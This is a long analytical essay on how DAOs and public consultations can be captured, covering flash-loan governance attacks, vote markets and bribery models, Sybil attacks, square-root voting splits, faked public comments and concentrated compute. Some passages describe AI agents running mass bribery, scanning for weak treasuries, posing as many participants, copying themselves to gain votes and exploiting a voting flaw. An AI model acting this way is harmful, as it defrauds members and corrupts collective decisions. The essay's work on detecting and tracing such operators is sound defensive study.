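A flash loan requires no collateral because the borrower takes it out and repays it within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void, so the lender risks nothing and can lend a very large sum to a stranger. Such a loan is useless for a vote that lasts several days. But Beanstalk, which issued a currency token meant to hold a stable value, had an emergency function that executed a proposal as soon as two thirds of the votes supported it. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion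 to reach that majority, passed a malicious proposal and repaid the loan. The attacker made about $76 million, while the damage came to about $182 million. Members can therefore lose more than a thief gains from the treasury.

Justin Sun's takeover of Steem in 2020 relied partly on votes that their owners had neither sold nor lent. Steem was a social media blockchain whose token holders elected operators, called witnesses, to run the network and approve software changes. In February 2020, Sun bought Steemit, the company behind Steem, along with a large stake that many users expected to stay out of elections. The witnesses froze this stake. In early March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens that their customers had deposited, which helped Sun replace the leading witnesses with his own candidates. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests.

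The dissenters then left and, on 20 March, launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain that kept users' balances but left out the disputed stake. They could do this because Steem's main assets were its software, records and users, all of which can move to a copy. Members of the example fund could copy its software too, but the $30 million would stay with whoever controlled the original.

The exchanges needed almost no money for these votes, so the purchase price of tokens is a poor guide to the risk of this kind of takeover. Exchanges also hold a sizeable share of the tokens at Aave and Ampleforth. A DAO's exposure depends on whether such custodians can vote with the tokens they hold, and on what they would lose if customers objected.

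### Renting and bribing

On a vote market, token holders rent out their votes and keep their tokens. At Paladin Lending, for example, holders put tokens in a pool. A customer pays a fee, and a smart contract delegates some of the pool's votes to the customer until the fee runs out. Customers never have access to the tokens, so they need no collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin's pools were too small for an attacker to take over a DAO with them alone. Fábrega and colleagues name Votium as another active market.

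These trades are public, so other members can react to them. Researchers have also designed secret markets, known as Dark DAOs. In the version *Liquefaction* (2024) describes, a holder gives up the power to sign voting messages, and a contract privately checks that the holder has votes and has handed over that power. The briber can then be sure that the holder won't take the money and vote the other way. A simpler version splits a DAO token's voting power and market value into two assets, but is less secret. Prototypes existed by 2024, but Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no Dark DAO in operation.

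A small holder has reason to sell their vote cheaply. Suppose an attack would wipe out their 1,500 tokens in the fund, worth $1 each, and their vote has a one in ten thousand chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell then saves them 15 cents on average, so an offer of $1 looks attractive. At that price, buying the votes of all 3,000 small holders would cost $3,000. The fund's third-largest voter, who has 1.2 million votes, could add these 4.5 million and win.

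Delegates may also be tempting targets because they can have millions of votes without owning the tokens, so a fall in the price costs them little. Feichtinger and colleagues think a delegate's reputation and the risk of prosecution discourage bribery. These deterrents are weaker for anonymous delegates.

### Bribes that cost almost nothing

Under some conditions a briber can win without paying any substantial bribe. The economist Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer offers to buy it at a very low price and fill it with houses. A sale needs two of the three votes, and all three neighbours oppose it. Say that each would lose $10,000. The developer promises every neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour now faces these results:

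| The other two neighbours | Voting no | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | nothing | gain of 1 cent |
| One votes yes, one votes no | nothing | loss of $10,000, payment of $10,000 and 1 cent |
| Both vote yes | loss of $10,000 | loss of $10,000, payment of 1 cent |

Voting yes is one cent better in every row, so all three vote yes. The sale would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the developer owes three cents. The neighbours have lost $30,000, even if the developer gains much less than that.

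In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a similar scheme, which he credited to Andrew Miller. It applies to a different kind of vote, in which people vote on whether a statement is true and a system pays a reward, P, to everyone who votes with the majority. Suppose P is $10 and the statement is false. An attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes "true", payable only if the majority votes "false". A voter who expects the others to vote "false" gets $10 for joining them and $11 for voting "true". A voter who expects the others to vote "true" gets nothing for "false" and $10 for "true". Everyone therefore votes "true", the system pays the rewards, and the attacker pays nothing.

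Dal Bó's developer promises the large sum for decisive votes, while Buterin's attacker promises it to voters on the losing side. In both cases, the promise changes how people vote, so the large sum never comes due. Votes on a DAO's treasury are closer to Dal Bó's example because members do not usually earn a reward for voting with the majority.

In the fund, members lose 30 cents per token if the treasury is taken. A briber could promise every voter one cent, plus 30 cents per token if their vote proves decisive. If everyone accepts, all 10 million votes are in favour. The proposal would still have 7.5 million without the largest voter, so nobody is decisive, and the briber pays about 3,000 voters a total of $30. The briber still has to show that the money for the larger promise exists. They would owe at most $1.65 million, if the three large voters passed the proposal with their 5.5 million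 votes and no others.

This depends on several assumptions:

- **The briber can reward decisive votes separately.** To do so, the briber has to see how each person voted, which a public ledger makes easy and a secret ballot would prevent. A developer who could pay only for yes votes, or only for the final result, would have to compensate two neighbours in full, at $20,000.
- **Voters believe the promise.** A smart contract that already holds the money would make it credible.
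- **Voters care only about the result and the money.** If voting yes also cost each neighbour $1,000 in shame or reputation, the developer would have to pay at least $3,000.
- **Voters cannot make binding agreements with one another.** Talking is not enough, because each neighbour would still gain a cent by breaking a promise to vote no. A contract that fined anyone who voted yes could make the bribe as expensive as they liked.
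- **The decision does not need unanimity.** If it did, every yes vote would be decisive and the developer would owe the full amount.
- **Nobody makes a competing offer.** Dal Bó adds that almost free capture can survive the threat of rivals if it costs them even a little to enter the contest.

Neither Dal Bó nor Buterin documents a vote won this way. Dal Bó points to American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent. His model could explain such a large return, but the politicians might have granted the benefits anyway. Buterin observes that blockchains secured by computing power are open to the same attack and have survived. He suggests that enough participants may be altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

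### Whether dispersed votes are safer

Fábrega and colleagues also use voting-bloc entropy to prove several theorems about bribery. According to one, bribery lowers a DAO's entropy score, meaning that the DAO becomes more centralised, because bribed voters join the briber's bloc even though no tokens change hands. But the proof establishes only that the score cannot rise, since a few bribed members may not change the size of the largest bloc.

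Two more theorems show that the more decentralised a DAO is, the more tokens a member has to corrupt to guarantee a result, and the more people an outsider has to corrupt. In the fund, an outsider needs only the three largest voters. If 3,000 people had equal shares of the votes, the outsider would need 1,501. Fábrega and colleagues call bribery on this scale systemic, and conclude that the risk of it rises with decentralisation. But the theorems show only that successful bribery of a dispersed DAO must involve many people, not that it is more likely or costs less in total.

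Other work suggests that bribery may indeed cost less. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies miners, who supply the computing power that secures some blockchains. Someone who bribes a majority of them can attack the chain. A small miner's decision hardly affects whether the attack succeeds, and others bear most of the damage, so each miner will accept a small bribe. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) reaches a similar result for committees. The cheapest method is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority, because each member then expects the proposal to pass anyway. Larger committees cost less to capture, as do those that vote openly or one after another. DAOs generally vote in both of these ways, since their votes are public and arrive over several days.

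A further theorem concerns quadratic voting, which tries to limit large holders by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A holder with a million tokens has 1,000 votes, and so do a hundred people with 100 tokens each. If the hundred ask no more for their votes than they would without quadratic voting, a briber can match the large holder by paying people who own only 10,000 tokens between them. Fábrega and colleagues note that committed members may ask for more because their votes now matter more, so the rule helps a briber most where members are least committed.

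Spreading votes among many people still protects an institution against a few colluding insiders, but it protects against bribery mainly when contacting that many people is difficult and expensive.

### What AI agents could change

The completed and attempted takeovers described above used ordinary trading, lending and voting tools, and none of the methods requires AI. Any claim about what AI agents would add to these methods is a prediction based on the work that attackers have to do now.

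Part of the work of a takeover is finding a weak institution. Pahari and colleagues read the code and documents of 48 DAOs to learn how each one starts, counts and executes votes. An AI agent could do this for thousands of small DAOs and compare the value of each treasury with the price of a voting majority every day. Obscurity would then offer less protection. After two quiet years, Indexed Finance faced two attackers within a week, which suggests that some targets are safe only until somebody notices them. Defenders could use the same search to find their own weaknesses first.

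Negotiation is the other expense. Dal Bó thought that complicated offers might lead to long arguments with voters, and that bribing a whole electorate would probably require advertising in the mass media. An AI agent could make 3,000 private offers, answer questions and adjust each price, which would remove much of what has made large-scale bribery impractical.

AI delegates could make bribes easier or harder to refuse. A delegate told to maximise its owner's income would take the extra cent in Dal Bó's example, with no shame to overcome. An owner could instead tell it to reject all payments for votes. Delegates might also sign binding agreements with one another to resist a briber, which Dal Bó's neighbours could not do.

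AI delegates could also make buying votes more expensive by raising turnout. If they doubled the fund's usual turnout to 20 million votes, all of them against the attacker, the net cost in the earlier calculation would rise from $11.5 million to $33 million, more than the treasury is worth. This protection works only if the new votes are independent of the attacker and of one another.

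## Finding the operators behind many agents

The example fund's ledger looks the same whether three operators or three thousand run its AI delegates. A rule that counts participants is therefore only as reliable as someone's ability to find out how many operators there are.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, gave the attack its name and basic theory. Douceur was studying networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it, but this protection fails if one machine is posing as several.

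A member of the network can learn whether two strangers are distinct by asking an authority, by testing them, or by taking other members' word for it. Douceur showed that tests and vouching fail in a large network that has no authority:

- A test has to be a task that one weak machine could not do twice in the time allowed, such as a hard puzzle. Someone with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass it a thousand times.
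- If newcomers take the test at different times, one machine can pass it again and again, and there is no limit on the false identities.
- If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, someone who already has five false identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even someone with one weak machine can exploit vouching. Among 100 honest members, they can show a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20.

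The authority can be informal. Some networks told machines apart by their internet addresses, so they relied on the bodies that allocate addresses, perhaps without their designers noticing.

AI agents remove much of the labour that used to limit such attacks. Someone who wanted a hundred fake members in a forum once had to write in a hundred voices, and moderators could look for bad grammar and copied text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes detection by those signs as obsolete. An agent can answer questions and maintain a consistent character for months.

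An operator who runs many accounts weakens every rule that counts participants, including one vote per member, a requirement that proposals have fifty sponsors, a quorum of people, and an average of members' ratings. Random selection doesn't help. If one operator runs 900 of 1,000 accounts, a jury of twelve chosen by lot will contain about eleven of them.

### Agent counts on Moltbook and in a public registry

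Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read the site's database, which listed the agents' owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per person. Nothing limited how fast an owner could register agents, so a short program could have added millions. The site also didn't check that an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as agents with a simple web request.

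Most of the registered agents did little or nothing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed fourteen days of posts and comments and found that 55,932 agents, fewer than 4% of those registered, had written any of them.

Li also tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people prompted. Moltbook agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests automation and irregular posting suggests human prompting. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest fell in between.

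The support for this method is mixed, because Li explains two findings in ways that are hard to reconcile. After the security breach, the site closed for 44 hours and reset every agent's login. Li found that most of the agents that came back in the first six hours were irregular, and takes this as confirmation, reasoning that their owners were paying attention. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular agents over the next few days, and attributes this to their needing no manual reconfiguration.

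The distinction between agents that post on their own and agents that a person prompts matters less to an assessor than it seems to. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules come from text files that a person writes. Even an agent that posts every four hours without help has an operator, who can rewrite those files at any time.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of coordination in 3,734 of 27,269 agents, or 13.7%. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times. Li identified four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator, but acknowledges as evidence against this that their comments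 varied more than those of ordinary accounts. The timing shows that the accounts were coordinated, but not how many people ran them.

Moltbook is therefore good evidence that a count of agents can be nearly useless as a count of people, but poor evidence about governance, because its agents had no treasury to spend and no binding decisions to make. They could vote posts up or down, but that count was unreliable too. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents they observed, and another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Zhang and colleagues' keyword search found almost 100,000 mentions of governance on the site, but that does not show that the agents governed anything. An institution with even basic limits on registration might also fare much better.

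Agent counts have proved just as weak in a more commercial setting. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, with ratings from their clients, so that strangers can decide which agents to trust. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains up to May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets (the accounts that hold a blockchain's tokens) owned 58.5% of the agents. The figure was only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain, but operators there may have used a new wallet for each agent, so control was not necessarily less concentrated.

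The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single top rating would cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents and lift the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. If a DAO chose its AI delegates by these scores, operators could in effect appoint their own agents.

### Why square-root voting fails without identity checks

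Square-root voting, the form of quadratic voting in the bribery example, is meant to limit the power of large holders, but they can get around it by splitting their tokens among several wallets. A holder with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes. If the holder spreads the tokens over 100 wallets, each wallet has 100 tokens and gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000 votes.

If wallets cost nothing, the holder could keep splitting and gain votes without limit. In practice each wallet costs something in transaction fees, and supporters of square-root voting have suggested that such costs make the attack impractical. Bennett and colleagues tested this mathematically. Suppose an attacker has a budget a, pays a fixed cost p to set up the attack, and pays c for each wallet, with everything measured in tokens. With n wallets, each one ends up with (a − p)/n − c tokens, so the total number of votes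 is

n × √((a − p)/n − c) = √(n(a − p) − cn²).

This is largest when n = (a − p)/(2c). Each wallet then holds exactly c tokens, so the attacker spends half of the remaining budget on fees and half on tokens. The total comes to

(a − p) / (2√c).

Apart from the fixed cost, twice the money now buys twice the votes, as it does when each token carries one vote. Honest members who keep their tokens in one wallet still get only the square root of their token count in votes.

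In the example fund, square-root voting would cut the three largest voters' share of the votes from 55% to 3% if each of the 3,000 small holders had 1,500 tokens and every voter used only one wallet. About 120,000 votes would then be cast in total. But an outsider who used many wallets, at $1 in fees each, could match all of those votes for about $240,000, compared with $10 million under token-weighted voting. The fund's largest voter already owns ten times the tokens needed to do this.

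Higher fees would raise the outsider's cost, but only in proportion to the square root of the fee. To restore that cost to $10 million, the fund would have to charge about $1,730 per wallet, which is more than a small holder's whole stake.

Other formulas have the same problem. Bennett and colleagues prove that if a wallet of some size has any votes, an attacker can fill many wallets of that size and gain votes at least in proportion to the money spent. A minimum balance only changes how much the attacker must put in each wallet. A fee that rose with each extra wallet could work, but the institution would need to know which wallets belong to the same person.

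To see how much this matters in practice, they recalculated 50 real proposals, the ten most recent from each of five DAOs as of April 2026. The five were Compound, Uniswap, ENS (which runs a naming system for Ethereum), and the blockchain networks Arbitrum and ZKsync. They used each account's votes, and the token price and transaction fees at the time, to calculate what an attacker would have paid to match all the votes cast. The table gives the average for each DAO.

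| DAO | One vote per token | Square-root voting |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

At Uniswap, an attacker who kept the same $74,900 in a single wallet would have had only 0.38% of the votes needed, so nearly all of the attacker's power comes from splitting it across wallets.

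These estimates rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. Bennett and colleagues assume that the fixed cost is zero, that nobody turns out to resist, and that everyone else votes from the same accounts as before. The last assumption is doubtful, because a delegate with a million delegated tokens in one account would have only 1,000 votes under the new rule. Holders would have good reason to stop delegating and vote for themselves, and some would split their own tokens across accounts. Even if these changes made the honest vote ten times larger, the attack on Uniswap would cost about $750,000, far less than $300 million.

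An identity check changes the result because it limits how many wallets one person can use. One example is proof of personhood, a method of showing that an account belongs to one distinct person. An outsider in the example fund who could use only one wallet would get 490 votes for $240,000.

Another approach is to give newcomers little influence until they have a record. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes this for groups of AI agents that vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. A new agent votes with the minimum weight and cannot review others' work. The rule performed well as part of a larger system in a simulation with 100 agents, but Johnson left a full analysis of attacks to later work. The minimum weight is above zero, so by Bennett and colleagues' argument enough newcomers could still outvote everyone else. A patient operator could also build up a good record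 for each agent first.

### Consultations where volume stands in for votes

Public agencies often invite comments before they decide. These comments have no formal weight, but a large number of them can look like public opinion to the people who vote on the decision.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales of home heaters from gas to electric. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Most items before the board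 attract only a handful of comments.

Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. Five replies are too few to estimate the share of false comments in the whole batch. Even if they were a random sample, that share could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the journalist Alison Takemura reports that several messages with different names came from the same CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

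It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If one in 25 of them had agreed to send a comment, that alone would explain the 20,000. Any comments sent in people's names without their permission could also have been form letters produced without AI.

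It is even harder to establish what swayed the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article that it had made the decisive difference, but consultants have a commercial reason to make that claim. Insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, whose author watched the meeting online, reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes.

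But the board also faced other pressure. The regional gas utility had campaigned against the rules, and almost 40 local governments opposed them. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so the comments could have decided the outcome. Nobody has shown that they did, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires at least a plausible case that the comments had an appreciable effect.

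In March 2026 the agency was still considering a secure portal for comments. Checking names would have exposed the false comments, but it would not have shown the board how much the genuine ones were worth as evidence, because thousands of real people may repeat one claim from one leaflet. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates the same problem with AI agents that all report on a single piece of evidence. Someone who treats the reports as independent makes predictions that get rapidly worse as the number of reports grows. The simulation has this dependence built in, so it illustrates the danger but does not measure how common it is. The result suggests that a board should count separate sources of evidence as well as separate people.

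### If AI systems had votes of their own

When agents act for people, an institution can in principle solve the problem by counting operators. This fails if an AI system has a vote in its own right because the institution exists partly to serve it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that copying would then break the principle of one person, one vote. The principle works among humans partly because nobody can produce adult voters on demand, but a digital mind could do so by copying itself. In a club split 60 to 40, one digital member of the minority could make 21 copies of itself and win 61 to 60. The copies might all be real individuals with equal moral claims, in which case there would be no fraud to expose.

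One reply is that copies should share the original's vote. Each of the 22 minds in the club would then have 1/22 of a vote, and copying would add no votes. This seems fair on the day of the copying. But after ten years of separate work and friendships, the copies may disagree as much as siblings do, and siblings each get a full vote, not a share of their parent's. The rule would also miss a developer who trained new minds to hold the same opinions instead of copying an old one.

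A waiting period would at least prevent anyone from creating voters the week before an election, but it would not stop someone who planned ahead. Bennett and colleagues make the same point about wallets, which an attacker can fill months before a vote.

An institution could also reserve a fixed share of the votes, say a third, for all digital minds together. Humans would then keep their majority no matter how many copies were made. But whoever made the most copies would control that third, which is usually enough to decide a close vote.

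The remaining options are to limit copying or to withhold the vote. Limits on copying would restrict something close to reproduction, which liberal societies mostly leave to individuals. Withholding the vote does no harm if digital minds have no interests of their own, but if they do, it leaves them with no say in decisions that affect them.

Any system that gives digital minds votes needs a way to tell one mind from another. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of trust between AI agents and blockchains, finds that no current standard provides one. Existing checks for humans rely on bodies or social ties, and the survey argues that neither carries over to AI. It suggests three possible substitutes, but each has a weakness. A technical fingerprint can show which model an agent runs on, but all copies of that model would have the same fingerprint. A statement from the operator is reliable only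 if the operator is honest. Requiring a deposit for each vote would give more votes to those with more money.

### Linking agents to one operator

An assessor of a present-day institution has the easier task of finding the people behind the agents. Several kinds of public record can help, though unrelated agents can leave the same traces as agents that share an operator.

| Sign of a common operator | Example | How unrelated agents could show it |
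|---|---|---|
| One account sent several wallets their first funds | Xiong and colleagues linked 59% to 91% of reviewers this way, depending on the blockchain | An exchange may pay many customers from one account |
| Someone registered many agents in one transaction | On Ethereum, 2.6% of registration transactions created 48% of the agents | A platform may register agents for its customers |
| Agents are active at the same times | Zhang and colleagues found 160 pairs whose activity overlapped by more than half | Agents on the same software may wake on the same schedule |
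| Agents post identical text | One text appeared under 136 names | Agents may copy a popular post |
| Names follow a pattern | The largest group had 141 numbered names | Different owners may keep a default name |

Accounts that share wording may not share an operator. On Moltbook, 17% of early content referred to "my human", a phrase that Li traced to the site's own instructions for agents. Different wording does not prove that accounts are independent either, as the four accounts with varied comments show. A sudden change in one account's style can be more informative. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a method that looks for such changes as a sign that the owner has sold the account or handed it over to software.

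The percentages in the table are shares of agents that show a sign. They are not error rates, which would require a list of the true operators to compare with. A wrong link can have a large effect. When Xiong and colleagues removed all ratings from reviewers with a common funder, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no ratings left. Two independent signs that point to the same group of accounts are much better evidence than one.

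A model provider's records can identify an operator more directly. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, developed a way to search them without revealing other customers' data:

1. An authorised investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a message.
2. The investigator notes the time and asks the provider to search its logs for that content within a short period.
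3. The provider finds the matching session and the customer account behind it. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result to the investigator.

In the researchers' tests, the provider found every code that reached the model unchanged. But some agents summarise or rewrite what they read, which can destroy a code. For these agents, the researchers used combinations of five broader features, such as the topic and tone of a conversation, and trained software to recognise them.

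| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web browsing | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security testing | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter threshold for web agents cut the false matches to 2.0%, but the software then found only 86.3% of the marked sessions.

Even a low rate of false matches produces many wrong matches when a provider has many customers. If 10,000 accounts are active during the search period, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A second search at another time would reduce the wrong matches to two or three if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for someone to review. The method also requires the provider's cooperation and cannot trace agents whose operators run a model on their own machines.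 It identifies customer accounts, and one operator may have several.

How much of this information an institution can demand depends on its setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A pension fund that accepts AI delegates can require each delegate's operator to register and declare any others it runs. A DAO that lets anyone open a wallet has to rely mostly on outside evidence.

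The assessor should recalculate the measures of concentration to include any links found. The example fund has a Nakamoto coefficient of 3. Suppose funding records suggest that the second-largest voter also runs delegates with a million of the small holders' votes. That voter would then have 2.8 million votes. Combined with the largest voter's 2.5 million, this would be a majority, so the coefficient would fall to 2. If the link is uncertain, the assessor can report both coefficients.

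Taking away someone's vote requires much stronger proof. If the fund disqualified every account that failed a test with a false-match rate of 1.5%, and all 3,000 of its small holders were genuine, about 45 of them would lose their votes.

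## How control of compute turns into influence

An operator who declares every agent may still have an advantage, because agents run on compute and some operators can afford far more of it than others. More compute lets an operator run more agents, or better ones. A company that owns compute can also refuse to run other people's agents. Some institutions award votes for the compute or money a member contributes.

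### What an agent costs

AI companies charge by the text token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Text tokens are unrelated to the tokens that carry votes. Suppose an agent reads a proposal and its forum discussion, which total 20,000 text tokens, or about 15,000 words. It then writes 2,000 text tokens, including its reasoning, vote and a short comment.

In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million text tokens read and $40 per million written for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for that company's best model. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and its small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs 10 and 50 cents, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) for Luna. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges 15 and 60 cents off-peak for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,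 which Franzen describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

| Model | Cost of one proposal | Proposals for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.3 cents | 333,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.42 cents | 238,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 6 cents | 16,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 cents | 4,200 |

A separate agent for each of the example fund's 3,000 small holders would therefore cost $9 per proposal on Luna and $720 on Astra. OpenAI takes 40% off requests that can wait eight hours, as they could in a vote that stays open for several days. It also charges much less for text that its systems have recently processed, so if thousands of Astra agents read the same proposal, each costs about 9 cents instead of 24.

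Comments are just as cheap to generate. Writing 20,000 different emails, as many as the Los Angeles air quality agency received through CiviClick, would cost about $9 if Luna read 2,000 text tokens of instructions and wrote 500 tokens for each email.

At these prices, compute hardly limits the number of simple agents an operator can use, but the need for separate identities often does. Under the fund's token-weighted voting, ten thousand extra agents add no votes. Under square-root voting, each new wallet in the earlier example costs $1, over 300 times the cost of having Luna read a proposal. If an institution allows one account per person, the operator has to find another person willing to lend an identity for each extra account. An institution worried about large numbers of simple agents will therefore gain more from checking identities than from finding out who owns the hardware.

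### Where more compute still wins

Investigating a proposal takes far more work than reading it. Suppose an agent checks a company that wants $1 million from the fund. It makes 100 web searches, reads a million tokens of new text, rereads nine million tokens, and writes 200,000 tokens. On Astra, the new text costs $10, the rereading $3.60, the writing $8 and the searches $1, for a total of $22.60.

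If the fund voted on 100 proposals a year, a small holder who paid for this research every time would spend $2,260 to protect tokens worth $1,500. The largest voter would spend the same amount to protect $2.5 million. The small holders could share one report for less than a cent each, but they would then all depend on whoever wrote it.

Greater usage offsets some of the benefit of falling prices. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD reports that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. At the lower price, a task that uses five times as many text tokens costs about the same as before. But the OECD says agents increase usage by orders of magnitude, so the effective cost of using AI may be rising. In the example, the investigation uses about 460 times as many text tokens as the simple reading.

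Heavy spending can also win votes through persuasion. If the fund's largest voter faces opposition from the other two large voters, it needs just over 2.5 million of the small holders' 4.5 million votes. If those votes would otherwise split evenly, it has to win over about one in nine of the small holders' votes that would go against it. Researching each small holder's interests and past comments as thoroughly as the company in the example would cost about $68,000, a small sum beside the $30 million treasury, though nobody knows how many votes the research would win.

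In a negotiation, each side can use compute to test more offers and respond faster. OpenAI sells a faster version of Astra at three times the normal price, rising to six times in March 2027. The extra speed could be worth the price in the last minutes of a close vote.

Some models aren't available to everyone who can pay for them. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, through a programme called Trusted Access, which suggests that the company chooses who can use it. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents. In a DAO, where code carries out the decisions, a member whose agent can find flaws in software has an advantage over one whose agent can't.

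Such an advantage may not last, because other developers release models that anyone can download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per version.

### Owning compute, renting it and cutting it off

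Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. These figures are estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they don't cover every owner.

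The owners of AI chips are often not their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes who owned those chips.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
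| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The order at the top is uncertain because the likely range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimates the world total in operation at roughly 16 million, so OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used less than a quarter of it.

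Even a perfect list of chip owners wouldn't show who can stop a particular agent. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and counts rented chips as the cloud company's. A developer that rents chips has a right to use them during the contract, but the cloud company physically controls them. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and others serve as collateral for loans, which could give a lender a say if the borrower defaults.

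A company can have the legal power to cut off service without owning any chips, because that power comes from contracts and the law. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) calls this "private governance", because terms of service can determine who gets access to a model and when a company may suspend an account. Governments have a similar power through export controls, which the OECD lists among the risks for countries that rely on foreign AI services. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

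A delegate in the example fund could therefore lose service because of its operator, its model provider, a cloud company, or a government with authority over any of them. Suppose the provider behind 2.6 million of the AI delegates' votes suspends their accounts on the last day of voting, before they vote. The total falls from 10 million votes to 7.4 million. The two largest voters have 4.3 million, which is now a majority, so the fund's Nakamoto coefficient drops from 3 to 2 without anyone buying a token. If the fund required a quorum of 8 million votes, the suspension would block every proposal instead.

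Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get an effective review. Reviews also need to be timely, because an appeal that takes a week doesn't help a member whose vote closes tonight.

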